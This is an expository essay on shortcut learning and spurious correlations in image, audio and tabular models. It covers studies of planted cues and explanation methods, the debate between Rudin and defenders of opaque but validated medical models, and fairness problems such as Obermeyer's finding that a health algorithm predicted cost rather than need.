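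Searching for a single part of the network that contains the shortcut is unlikely to work. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained image networks side by side on clean pictures and on pictures with a planted cue. They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on the clean pictures and others on the altered ones.

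An invented example shows how Tsoy and Konstantinov attribute error to different layers. On clean test pictures, a network trained on clean data gets 5% wrong, and one trained on altered data gets 35% wrong. If the early layers learn from clean data and only the later ones from altered data, the error is 15%. So 20 of the 30 extra points come from what the altered data did to the early layers. They call this spurious feature encoding. If the early layers learn from altered data and the later ones from clean data, and the error is 11%, then 6 extra points remain even though the later layers could have learned the right rule from clean data. This is core feature forgetting, the loss of useful information.

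Across four network designs and three datasets, no single block accounted for the whole effect. Early layers contributed most to encoding the cue and later layers to the loss of useful features, but the pattern varied considerably with the network and the data. *SpurAudio* found something similar in sound classifiers, where background noise already affected accuracy in the first layer and had its largest effect in the last.

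### Planted cues and people who don't know about them

In most demonstrations of these methods, the researchers already suspect the cue. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations would help someone who doesn't suspect it. The paper's example is an engineer who receives a trained network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

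They used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they added a cue to the training images of one class, such as the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

They then used an editing test to check which networks relied on the cue. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network had not assigned to the chosen class, added the cue, and counted how many the network then assigned to that class. They called a network defective if more than 85% of the images moved into the class, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class.

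Adebayo and colleagues scored how similar two heatmaps look, with 0.2 to 0.4 counting as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across four attribution methods for the hand X-rays.

| Heatmaps compared | Desired result | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective network on images with the cue, and a map that marks only the cue | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
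| Defective and normal networks, on images without the cue | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Defective and normal networks, on images with the cue | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The heatmaps revealed the tag if the image contained one, but not the blur. They also gave false positives. When a normal network, which did not use the tag, was given an image with a tag, its heatmap still resembled the tag-only map, with a score of 0.46 to 0.61. Guided backpropagation, which revealed the tag best, also had the highest score in the last row. Earlier studies had found that the results of such methods barely change when a network's later layers are changed, so these methods may highlight striking parts of an image whether or not the network uses them.

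The heatmaps in the COVID-19 study highlighted the side markers, but heatmaps of a network that ignored the markers might have done the same, so the finding is convincing because of the swaps.

The second row represents the engineer's situation, where no image has a tag. For three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, so the defective network's heatmaps looked different from the normal one's. But the engineer has no normal network to compare with, and the difference wouldn't identify a tag that isn't in the image.

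TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. It gave fewer false alarms. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints, the scores for defective and normal networks were too similar to tell apart.

Adebayo and colleagues also ranked the training images by how much each one influenced a given prediction. For an image with a tag, the defective network's top-ranked training images often had tags too, but a person has to choose such an image and notice the pattern. A common check of these rankings is the share of top-ranked images that come from the correct class. This share improved in defective networks, which could make them look more trustworthy.

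Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model, rated how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw only its predictions, and the others also saw heatmaps, TCAV scores or influential training images. The researchers told only one group about possible spurious cues.

Among people who had not been told what to look for, the median rating for the defective network was 4 without explanations and 3 with any type of explanation. Heatmaps and TCAV scores helped them somewhat to tell the two networks apart, since the normal network got a median of 4 with either. Influential training images lowered the normal network's rating to 3 as well. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and none of these groups clearly rejected the defective network. Among people who knew what to look for, only those with TCAV scores clearly rejected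 it, giving it a median rating of 2.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about unknown cues and proposes a measure for comparing different types of explanation. Adebayo and colleagues' result covers only images and a few methods from before 2022, so it doesn't show that explanations fail in general. Their user study is still good evidence that people given a set of heatmaps can't be relied on to notice a problem.

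### Letting software suggest the cue

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) use software to describe what the explanations have in common. They built five datasets of sound recordings, each with a different planted cue. In one, every clip of applause also contains laughter, and no clip of the other four sounds does.

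The method silences tenth-of-a-second segments of a clip and records how the classifier's output changes, to estimate which moments affect the output most. It keeps the top 10% and silences the rest. Six audio-language models then describe the remaining audio. For each sound, another language model lists the concepts that recur in the descriptions of 30 clips. The method keeps a concept if at least three of the six audio models support it.

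To find out which cues the classifiers had learned, Bolaños and colleagues compared each classifier's score on clips with and without the companion sound. The score is the average of the classifier's accuracy on the target sound and its accuracy on everything else.

| Target and companion | With companion | Without | Concepts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | Laughter, applause |
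| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | Speaking, water splashing |

The classifiers had learned four of the five shortcuts, all but the clock. The method clearly identified three of the four and described the other, wind, only as a "continuous sound". It didn't report a clock, and it never reported the companion sounds for classifiers trained without the planted cues.

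Bolaños and colleagues say this result has no false alarms, which is true of the cues they planted. But the method also listed other unexpected sounds, such as "sneezing" for the dogs, apparently because the audio models misidentified the sound of a small dog. For a classifier trained on applause without laughter, it listed "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise". Most of those clips did contain crowd noise, the beeps were probably music that the method had cut off abruptly, and the explosion was a misidentified burst of clapping. Someone who didn't know which cue was planted would have no obvious reason to worry more about laughter than about beeps.

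The method is therefore most useful for suggesting cues that the classifier may rely on. A person can listen to the clips behind each concept, remove the suspicious sound and run the classifier again. This addresses the main weakness of editing tests, which is that someone has to think of the cue first, but only for cues that the audio models can detect and describe.

### From finding a correlation to judging it

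Suppose men in an area are infected with COVID-19 more often than women, and an editing test shows that a network for detecting the disease uses signs of the patient's sex in the X-ray. Whether this is a problem depends on how the prediction is used, which the test doesn't measure. A hospital forecasting how many beds it will need may benefit from the extra accuracy for as long as the difference in infection rates lasts. A doctor who already knows the patient's sex and wants to know what the lungs show would be misled if she counted sex twice, once from her own knowledge and once through the network's prediction.

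The asthma rule was readable from the start, but it took doctors' knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma to recognise the danger.

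## Must people understand a correlation before relying on it?

The doctors who caught the asthma rule knew both what the model did with asthma and why asthmatic patients survived. A person can have one kind of knowledge without the other. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works. Someone can see from a model that fever raises its estimate of influenza without knowing why infections cause fever. A specialist in influenza may not know how an image network uses an X-ray.

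Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks people should be able to read any model they use for serious decisions, at least wherever an accurate readable model exists. Several philosophers of medicine reply that good test results are enough to justify relying on a model.

### The argument for readable models

Rudin's argument has three premises.

1. In medicine, criminal justice and similar fields, wrong predictions can do serious harm, so people need to be able to find a model's mistakes.
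2. A separate explanation of an opaque model will sometimes be wrong about that model.
3. If the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure, a developer who makes the effort can usually build a readable model that predicts about as well as an opaque one.

She concludes that developers should build readable models for such decisions instead of explaining opaque ones.

Her case against explanations is partly logical. If an explanation reproduced everything the model computes, it would be a readable model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and its user can't tell which cases those are. Even an explanation that always agreed with the model might use different inputs. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in American data. An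 explanation based on race could match many of its predictions even though the model doesn't use race.

This is a good argument against explanations that imitate a model, but it has less force against editing tests, which run the model itself. For example, when DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers on two X-rays, they saw what the network did with those images.

### Three rules against 130 factors

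Rudin's best-known evidence about accuracy concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. She compares it with a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
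- anyone with more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The two models have similar rates of true and false positives.

CORELS looks for the list f that minimises

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f).

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take too long, but CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them and finds the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

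A short list also gives clerks fewer chances to make typing errors. If they enter 1% of items wrongly, at random, a form with 130 items has a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% for a form with three items.

The comparison with COMPAS suggests only that courts gain no accuracy from a secret formula. It doesn't suggest that three rules can replace a neural network, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it. The comparison also doesn't show that either model predicts well.

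Her other examples are more relevant. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. Readable models were just as accurate, and a team that included Rudin won a prize with an additive model, the type that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid from records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The researchers made larger gains by reading their models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them.

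Rudin suggests that accurate readable models might be common because, if the data allow many different models to come close to the best accuracy, at least one of them is probably readable. D'Amour and colleagues found that many models can perform about equally well, but all 50 of their image networks were opaque. Having many good models improves the odds of finding a readable one but doesn't guarantee it. Where there is one, an expert can use her knowledge of the subject to choose among models with similar test scores.

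### Pictures and sound

Rudin makes her claim about accuracy most firmly for data with meaningful inputs. In image and speech recognition, where the raw inputs are pixels or sound files, she accepts that the choice of algorithm affects performance. But she thinks developers can make even image networks partly interpretable without losing accuracy. Her example is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training pictures, such as a blue jay's head. She reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the opaque ones they were built from.

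Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, doubts that the simplest readable models, such as regressions and decision trees, can diagnose diseases from medical images as well as deep networks can. All the studies in which models matched specialists at this task used deep networks. He thinks a hybrid model, a deep network with some readable parts, is more realistic for such tasks.

Grote's main example is a network for judging lumps in mammograms, built by Barnett, Rudin and others. Like the bird network, it compares regions of a new image with typical examples, in this case of lump edges, and shows the radiologist which regions and examples it used. Radiologists had marked these edges on some of the training images, and training penalised the network for relying on anything irrelevant. Its AUC was about 0.84, compared with 0.91 for radiologists. Grote says it is unclear how well an unconstrained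 network would have performed, so we don't know how much accuracy, if any, was lost by making the network readable. He also wonders whether a map built into a network's last layers is any more faithful than one added afterwards.

Grote nevertheless favours interpretable design. Some of the most accurate medical models' lead on benchmarks may be noise, and he expects constrained models to be more stable across hospitals. Where a real trade-off remains, he would give up some accuracy for a model whose behaviour people know reasonably well.

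The expected stability is still mostly unproven. Constraining a model to use only the edges of lumps probably helps. But a readable model can also rely on an unstable correlation, such as the asthma rule, which was very easy to read.

### The argument from reliability

The argument against requiring people to understand a correlation before relying on it starts from ordinary medical practice. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. The philosopher Alex John London uses both examples, as Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) report in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. The cardiologist Eric Topol adds electroconvulsive therapy, which is highly effective for severe depression though nobody knows why.

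1. Medicine rightly uses treatments that nobody can explain, if careful tests show that they work.
2. Knowledge of the causes of disease has so many gaps that explanations based on it often mislead.
3. Choosing a less accurate model puts patients at risk.

Hospitals should judge a model by the standard they apply to a drug, preferably with a randomised trial, and shouldn't reject it because it is opaque. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is assurance that other benefits make up for the lost accuracy.

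Plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, because in theory this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Someone who judges a model by whether its correlations sound plausible could make the same mistake.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reach a similar conclusion from computer simulation, where nobody can follow every step of the calculation either. They list four grounds for believing a system's results:

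- its outputs agree with known solutions and with experimental data,
- its results do not depend on some artefact of the model,
- it has a record of use, including failures, and
- experts have judged it sound.

Durán and Jongsma also attack transparency directly. They argue that if a second program explains what an opaque model does, people need a reason to believe the second program, and the same problem arises if that program is opaque too. This is a good objection to explanations produced by separate software, and Rudin would agree with it. It doesn't apply to a list of three rules, which people can read without a second program. Durán and Jongsma answer Rudin only briefly on this point. They ask whether insisting on interpretable algorithms would defeat the purpose of using AI at all, which assumes that interpretable models would be much worse.

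They also weaken their claim that trust in results does not require transparency by later calling transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. Grote objects that their formal definition sets a low bar, since it only requires a reliable system to be right more often than an unreliable one.

### What a trial adds to a test score

The strength of the drug analogy depends on how well the model has been tested. Developers mostly report retrospective accuracy, which they measure by comparing a model's outputs with outcomes in old records. Drug regulators would not accept equivalent evidence for a new drug.

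In a randomised trial of a model, chance decides whether each patient gets care guided by the model or the usual care. The two groups are therefore alike on average in age, severity of illness and everything else, recorded or not. If one group does better by more than chance would explain, the difference is due to using the model. That difference includes the effects of how doctors acted on the predictions, so a trial could have revealed the harm done by the radiotherapy model whose AUC rose because patients died.

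However, patients may die during a trial of a harmful rule. In the invented hospital, where a triage rule raised deaths from 95 to 115 per 1,000 patients, a trial would need about 3,700 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By then, the rule would have caused about 74 deaths. If the researchers compared only asthmatic patients, of whom 25% die if sent home and 5% if treated in intensive care, they would need only about 46 in each group, but they would first have to suspect that asthma was the problem. The doctors who read the real rule suspected this at once, so no patient had to die for the problem to be found.

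Trial designers who can read a model may therefore know where to look for such a problem. If the model is a network that nobody can read, a large trial with many subgroups may be the only way to find it.

### Does a model travel as well as a drug?

Grote's main objection to the analogy is that a model that performs well in a trial may not perform well elsewhere, even at another hospital in the same city. With drugs, researchers often claim that an effect will carry over to ordinary practice if the trial included the relevant groups of patients, though philosophers dispute how far this is true. Grote mentions a model that had outperformed eye specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease during development, but couldn't grade many photographs taken at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

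There is a good reason for this difference. For decades nobody knew how aspirin worked, but pharmacists knew what was in the tablet. A pharmacist in Indiana could check that her tablets contained the compound used in the trial, and the compound acted on the body, which is much the same in Indiana as elsewhere. A hospital that buys an opaque model doesn't know which features of an image the model relies on. The model will probably work at that hospital if it relies on shadows on the lung, but probably won't if it relies on a metal token in the corner of the image. Without knowing which one it relies on, the hospital can't make the kind of check the pharmacist could.

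Developers also retrain their models, whereas a drug's formula stays the same. Two versions of a model with the same test score can behave differently in a new clinic.

Durán and Jongsma accept that a model's reliability varies from place to place. Their example is Watson for Oncology, which advised on cancer treatment and was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. They also compare opaque models to MRI scanners, which doctors use without fully understanding them. But physicists and engineers do understand scanners and can work out why one has produced a bad image, whereas often nobody can work out why a neural network has made an error.

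The analogy with drugs therefore supports relying on a correlation that nobody can name, as long as the evidence is of the kind we expect for drugs and comes from settings like the one where people will use the model. A high score on old records from one hospital is far weaker evidence than this standard requires. A new scanner or a retrained model requires new evidence.

### What people want from interpretability

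People disagree about this partly because they want interpretability for different reasons. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) distinguishes five: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions.

He finds trust the vaguest of these. If trusting a model just means expecting it to be accurate, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. But people may also want to know *which* cases a model gets right. If it fails only where doctors fail too, they can hand over the decision without losing accuracy, but if it fails on cases that doctors find easy, someone should keep checking it. Developers can find this out by comparing the model's errors with the doctors', without understanding how the model works.

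Whether to trust a correlation depends mostly on transferability, meaning whether the model will keep working when conditions change. Seeing which correlation the model uses helps people judge this, because they may know that the correlation is about to change even though the data contain no sign of it. Causality matters if someone plans to change the outcome, as a hospital does, and much less if they only want to forecast it.

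People also use models for information that they combine with their own. Rudin gives the example of a judge who receives a COMPAS score. The score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so the judge has to allow for it separately, but she may not know this. With a readable model she could see what was missing. This is a strong reason to want readability even if the correlations are perfectly stable. (Fairness raises questions of its own, which accuracy scores do little to answer.)

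Lipton also doubts that linear models are always easier to understand than neural networks. A person can work through a short formula by hand, but not one with thousands of terms. Even an easily read weight may mislead. In Lipton's example, the link between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on which other variables the model includes.

Suppose a town has 1,000 old and 1,000 young residents. Vaccination cuts the risk of flu from 10% to 6% for the old and from 2% to 1% for the young, and 80% of the old but only 20% of the young get vaccinated. Then 50 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 36 of the 1,000 unvaccinated. A model whose only input is vaccination is as easy to understand as a model can be, and its reader would correctly learn that vaccinated people in this town are more likely to catch flu. But the reader would need knowledge from outside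 the model to see that age explains the difference and that nobody should skip the vaccine.

### Do people notice bad correlations?

Rudin's case depends on people finding mistakes in the models they read. Experts sometimes do, as they did with the asthma rule. But Grote cites 2021 work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues which suggests that people have trouble detecting errors even in quite simple interpretable models, because they have too much information to take in. If so, showing people more of a model can make them worse at checking it.

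Explanations of opaque models don't reliably solve this either. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, people who hadn't been told what to look for seldom clearly rejected a defective network. Grote describes a study by Tschandl and colleagues in which medical students learned from heatmaps to look at signs they would otherwise have missed, but whether such explanations reduce diagnostic errors remained an open question. As of 2023, Grote knew of no study that had tested whether explanation methods help medical professionals in realistic clinical conditions.

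Clinicians also make mistakes by following models too readily. Grote cites many experiments in which faulty algorithmic diagnoses misled them, and reports that junior clinicians tend to defer to the model.

These findings weaken the claim that readability alone protects patients. They give less reason to doubt the value of having a few specialists inspect a model before anyone uses it. A doctor with a queue of patients has only minutes for each prediction, while the doctors who discussed the asthma rule were examining the model itself and had time to ask why the pattern was there.

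### A less accurate model that doctors use

Hatherley and colleagues reply to London with a different argument, that a more accurate model need not lead to better health because patients benefit from a diagnosis only if someone acts on it sensibly. They cite research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. This aversion is most common among experts, among people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and when the algorithm seems opaque.

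Suppose doctors alone are right in 80% of cases, an opaque model in 92% and a readable one in 88%. Doctors follow the opaque model half the time and the readable one 90% of the time, whether or not the model is right in that case. They then reach the correct answer in 0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 80% = 86% of cases with the opaque model and 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 80% = 87.2% with the readable one. The opaque model would lead to more correct answers only if doctors followed it more than 60% of the time.

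Different numbers could easily reverse this result. Readability loses some of its advantage if it makes doctors less alert to a model's errors. Doctors' habits can also change with training. Hatherley and colleagues say that even if the preference for readable models is a prejudice, developers have reason to respect it so that hospitals adopt their systems. That is a sensible point about adoption, but it doesn't show whether the model's correlations are safe.

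Their objection is also weaker against London than against people who cite accuracy scores alone. Grote credits London with insisting that researchers evaluate models by what happens to patients. If a trial measures patient outcomes, its results already reflect the effect of doctors ignoring the model's advice. Hatherley and colleagues object only to a general rule that accuracy comes first. They think opaque models could bring large benefits and don't want to ban them.

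Durán and Jongsma accept that a doctor with good reason to believe a prediction still has to decide what to do about it. If a reliable model warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another may wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both are putting safety first, and understanding the model's correlations would not settle which is right.

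### Evidence that would change minds

Rudin says she has yet to meet a high-stakes problem that needs a fully opaque model. A clear counterexample would be a task with meaningful inputs on which skilled people tried hard to build a readable model and still fell well short, including on cases from new places. One of her own proposals would help to find such tasks. She suggests requiring any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. (She also considers a stricter rule, which would forbid opaque models for certain decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists.)

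Her argument would also be weaker if specialists with plenty of time could not find bad correlations in readable models. To test this, researchers could plant a false pattern in hospital records, fit an additive model and an opaque network to the records, and give the two models to different teams of doctors. One group would see the additive model's curves, and the other would see the network's test results broken down by type of patient. If both groups missed the pattern equally often, the additive model's readability would have added little protection.

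Defenders of reliability should worry if opaque models that had succeeded in randomised trials often failed in another hospital because they relied on a cue that a person would have spotted. Repeated success in hospitals with different scanners, patients and routines would count against Grote's objection.

Settling the dispute between London and Hatherley et al. would require a trial comparing usual care, care with the most accurate opaque model, and care with a slightly less accurate readable one. If patients did best with the opaque model even though doctors sometimes ignored it, a hospital would have little reason to give up accuracy for readability.

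## When is an accurate correlation still unfair or unlawful to use?

A model can predict accurately in every setting where it is used and still treat some people unfairly. Harm is one reason researchers reject correlations, but the word covers several objections. The model may accurately predict the wrong quantity. One of its inputs may stand in for race, sex or another legally protected trait. Or people may think it wrong to judge anyone by a certain input, however well it predicts. A developer can fix the first problem by choosing a better target, but a more accurate model won't satisfy someone who thinks insurers shouldn't use credit records.

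### Predicting cost instead of need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software used each patient's insurance claims from one year to produce a risk score for the next. Patients in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

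The software's inputs did not include race. Its score predicted the cost of each patient's care, and it was about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

But the programme was for patients with the greatest health needs, who are not always the most expensive ones. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore checked the score against both cost and health. If R is the score and Y is an outcome, the score is unbiased for that outcome when

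E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

which means that patients with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race. This roughly holds when Y is cost. It fails when Y is the number of active chronic illnesses. At the 97th percentile, where patients start to qualify automatically, Black patients had 4.8 such illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure than White patients with the same score.

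The scores differ from needs because spending depends on how much care patients get as well as how ill they are. Care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible causes, such as poor transport, work demands, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

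To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They compared White patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it, and swapped a pair whenever the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the patients on either side were equally ill. Among patients who qualified automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure describes an ideal, because the swaps used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a model can only predict. The researchers also trained three new models on the same inputs, again without race, to predict different outcomes.

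| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of active chronic illnesses in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models are fairly similar in how well they find costly or ill patients, but the last one selects almost twice as many Black patients as the first. A hospital that compared the models only on how accurately they predict cost would choose the first.

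The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to a combination of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They kept the same inputs and training method, so the correlations were usable with a better target.

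Doctors' judgement corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

An insurer could still use the original score to plan next year's budget. Counting illnesses has its own weakness, since it misses undiagnosed diseases. The criminal justice tool COMPAS has a similar problem because it predicts arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes.

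### Why deleting the trait is not enough

Even with the right target, leaving out a protected trait doesn't remove its influence if other inputs reveal it.

Suppose a bank lends to two groups of equal size. In the first group, 20% of borrowers default and 80% live in the north of the city. In the second, 10% default and 80% live in the south. Within each group, northerners and southerners default equally often, so a model given both group and district would use only the group.

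If the bank removes group membership from the inputs and retrains the model, the model forecasts a default rate of 18% for the north and 12% for the south. The average forecast is 16.8% for the first group and 13.2% for the second, so 3.6 points of the original 10-point gap remain. If the bank adds enough other inputs to identify a person's group 99% of the time, the gap widens to 9.6 points. Removing group membership also creates errors, because northerners in the second group now get a forecast of 18% although only 10% of them default.

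The bank could instead follow Caruana's advice to keep a suspect input, here the group, during training and neutralise it afterwards. If the bank did this by giving every applicant the average value for the group input, everyone would get a forecast of 15%. But the bank would need to know its borrowers' groups to fit this model. Regulation B, the main American rule on discrimination in lending, generally forbids lenders from asking about race, with exceptions such as home loans.

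A developer can check whether an input is only a stand-in for group membership by seeing whether it still predicts the outcome within each group. In this example, the district doesn't predict it. If it did, perhaps because northern employers had closed, the bank would have a reason to use the district that had nothing to do with group membership.

An input can pass this check and still be unfair to use. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of a parole model that leaves out ethnicity but includes the number of previous offences, which can reflect racial bias in past policing. A developer who removed every input affected by past bias might have few inputs left.

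Kusner and Loftus suggest building a causal model of how the data arose and using it to test whether a person's prediction would have been different if they had belonged to another group. If it would have been the same, the prediction is counterfactually fair. In their example, a visa algorithm that uses only a person's type of work is counterfactually fair with respect to religion, while one that uses country of origin or religion may not be. If country of origin also influences the work people do, then predictions based on work still depend indirectly on country of origin. Kusner and Loftus acknowledge that many causal models can fit the same data, so developers also need experiments and expert knowledge.

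### Race, sex and age in medical images

Neural networks can recognise a patient's race, sex and age from an X-ray far better than radiologists can, and the image has no race column that a developer could delete. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, investigated whether this makes diagnoses less fair. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, each to detect fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart or the absence of any abnormality.

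To see how much a network's features revealed about a trait, researchers froze the features and trained a simple classifier to predict the trait from them. They measured unfairness by the fairness gap, the difference between two groups in the rate of mistakes most likely to delay treatment: missing a disease or calling an ill patient healthy. For enlarged hearts, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 was about 20 percentage points.

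Networks whose features revealed more about a trait tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising healthy X-rays, 0.71 for race in detecting fluid and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. Yang and colleagues conclude that the networks use demographic traits as shortcuts. This is plausible, but a network can encode a trait without using it, and gaps can arise in other ways. For example, if a disease is more common among older patients, a well-calibrated model with a single cut-off will usually miss a smaller share of the older patients who have it than of the younger ones.

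The researchers then tried to correct the networks with methods such as group DRO and training each network so that a second network could not recover the trait from its features. On new patients from Boston, such methods closed the gap for enlarged hearts with little change in AUC. But among the networks trained to identify healthy X-rays, those with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups.

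This trade-off is partly mathematical. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain that a model can't have both equal error rates and equal calibration in two groups, except in special cases such as perfect prediction or equal rates of disease. The lung shadow in the two-input example had the same error rates at two hospitals, but it was a much weaker sign of illness at the one where the disease was rarer. The dispute over COMPAS was about these two kinds of equality. The news organisation ProPublica objected that the tool's error rates differed by race, and its maker replied that the scores were calibrated.

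Yang and colleagues next tested the Boston networks on images from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over consistently. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and trait, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in another 3, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was positive but weak.

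One network trained in California misclassified ill patients as healthy at almost the same rate for men and women there. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

A developer without data from the new hospital therefore shouldn't simply choose the network with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Across 42 combinations of dataset, task and trait, networks whose features revealed the least about a trait had smaller gaps in new places. This is possibly because a correction can balance two groups' errors in a way that works only for the original mix of patients, while a network that encodes less about the trait needs less rebalancing. *Drop the shortcuts* found that altering the training images also made race harder to detect and improved fairness.

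This problem persists in larger, more general models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared one such model with board-certified radiologists and found larger disparities between demographic groups in the model's diagnoses than in the radiologists'.

Removing every trace of a trait can also be a mistake. Sex influences the risk of breast cancer, so a model that ignored it would lose medically relevant information. Yang and colleagues say that a model's reliance on such a trait should match the trait's true causal effect. They also warn that equalising error rates can make a model worse for all groups.

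### Credit scores and the price of car insurance

Some people object to an input even if the model predicts an appropriate target and the input isn't merely a proxy for a protected trait. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) calls information "normatively excluded" if it should play no part in a decision, and gives sexual orientation in hiring as an example. Credit scores in car insurance are a harder case, because bad credit is not a protected trait.

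American car insurers have used credit scores to set prices since the early 1990s. Insurance law there largely follows the principle of actuarial fairness, under which a price is fair if it reflects what the customer will probably cost the insurer. Regulators did not readily accept credit scores, even though the scores predict claims. To find out why, Kiviat (2019), in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices*, studied more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings from public debates.

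Regulators doubted the correlation at first, but statistical studies convinced most of them within a few years. They then wanted to know why people with low scores made more claims. Insurers thought the reason was irrelevant. At a Florida hearing in 2009, the actuary Michael Miller said that every risk factor would fail a test that required causation, since past accidents do not cause future accidents either.

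Kiviat found that most officials wanted a plausible explanation, not statistical proof of causation, so that they could judge whether the people who would pay more deserved to. Industry representatives suggested that people who are careless with money are also careless on the road. Jay Bradford, the insurance commissioner of Arkansas, argued instead that a driver on the minimum wage has to claim for a $400 repair, while a richer driver pays for it without claiming.

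Both explanations fit the correlation between scores and claims, and under either one, people with low scores cost the insurer more. But many officials accepted charging people more for being careless and not for being poor. Researchers could use data to compare the explanations, for example by checking whether low scores also predict accidents that nobody claims for. When a congressman asked in 2010 whether scores predict accidents, a witness said he had seen no study showing that they do.

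Officials also asked why people had low scores. Some had lost a job, divorced or fallen ill. Others had always paid cash and so had little credit history. A lender's failure to report information could lower a score too.

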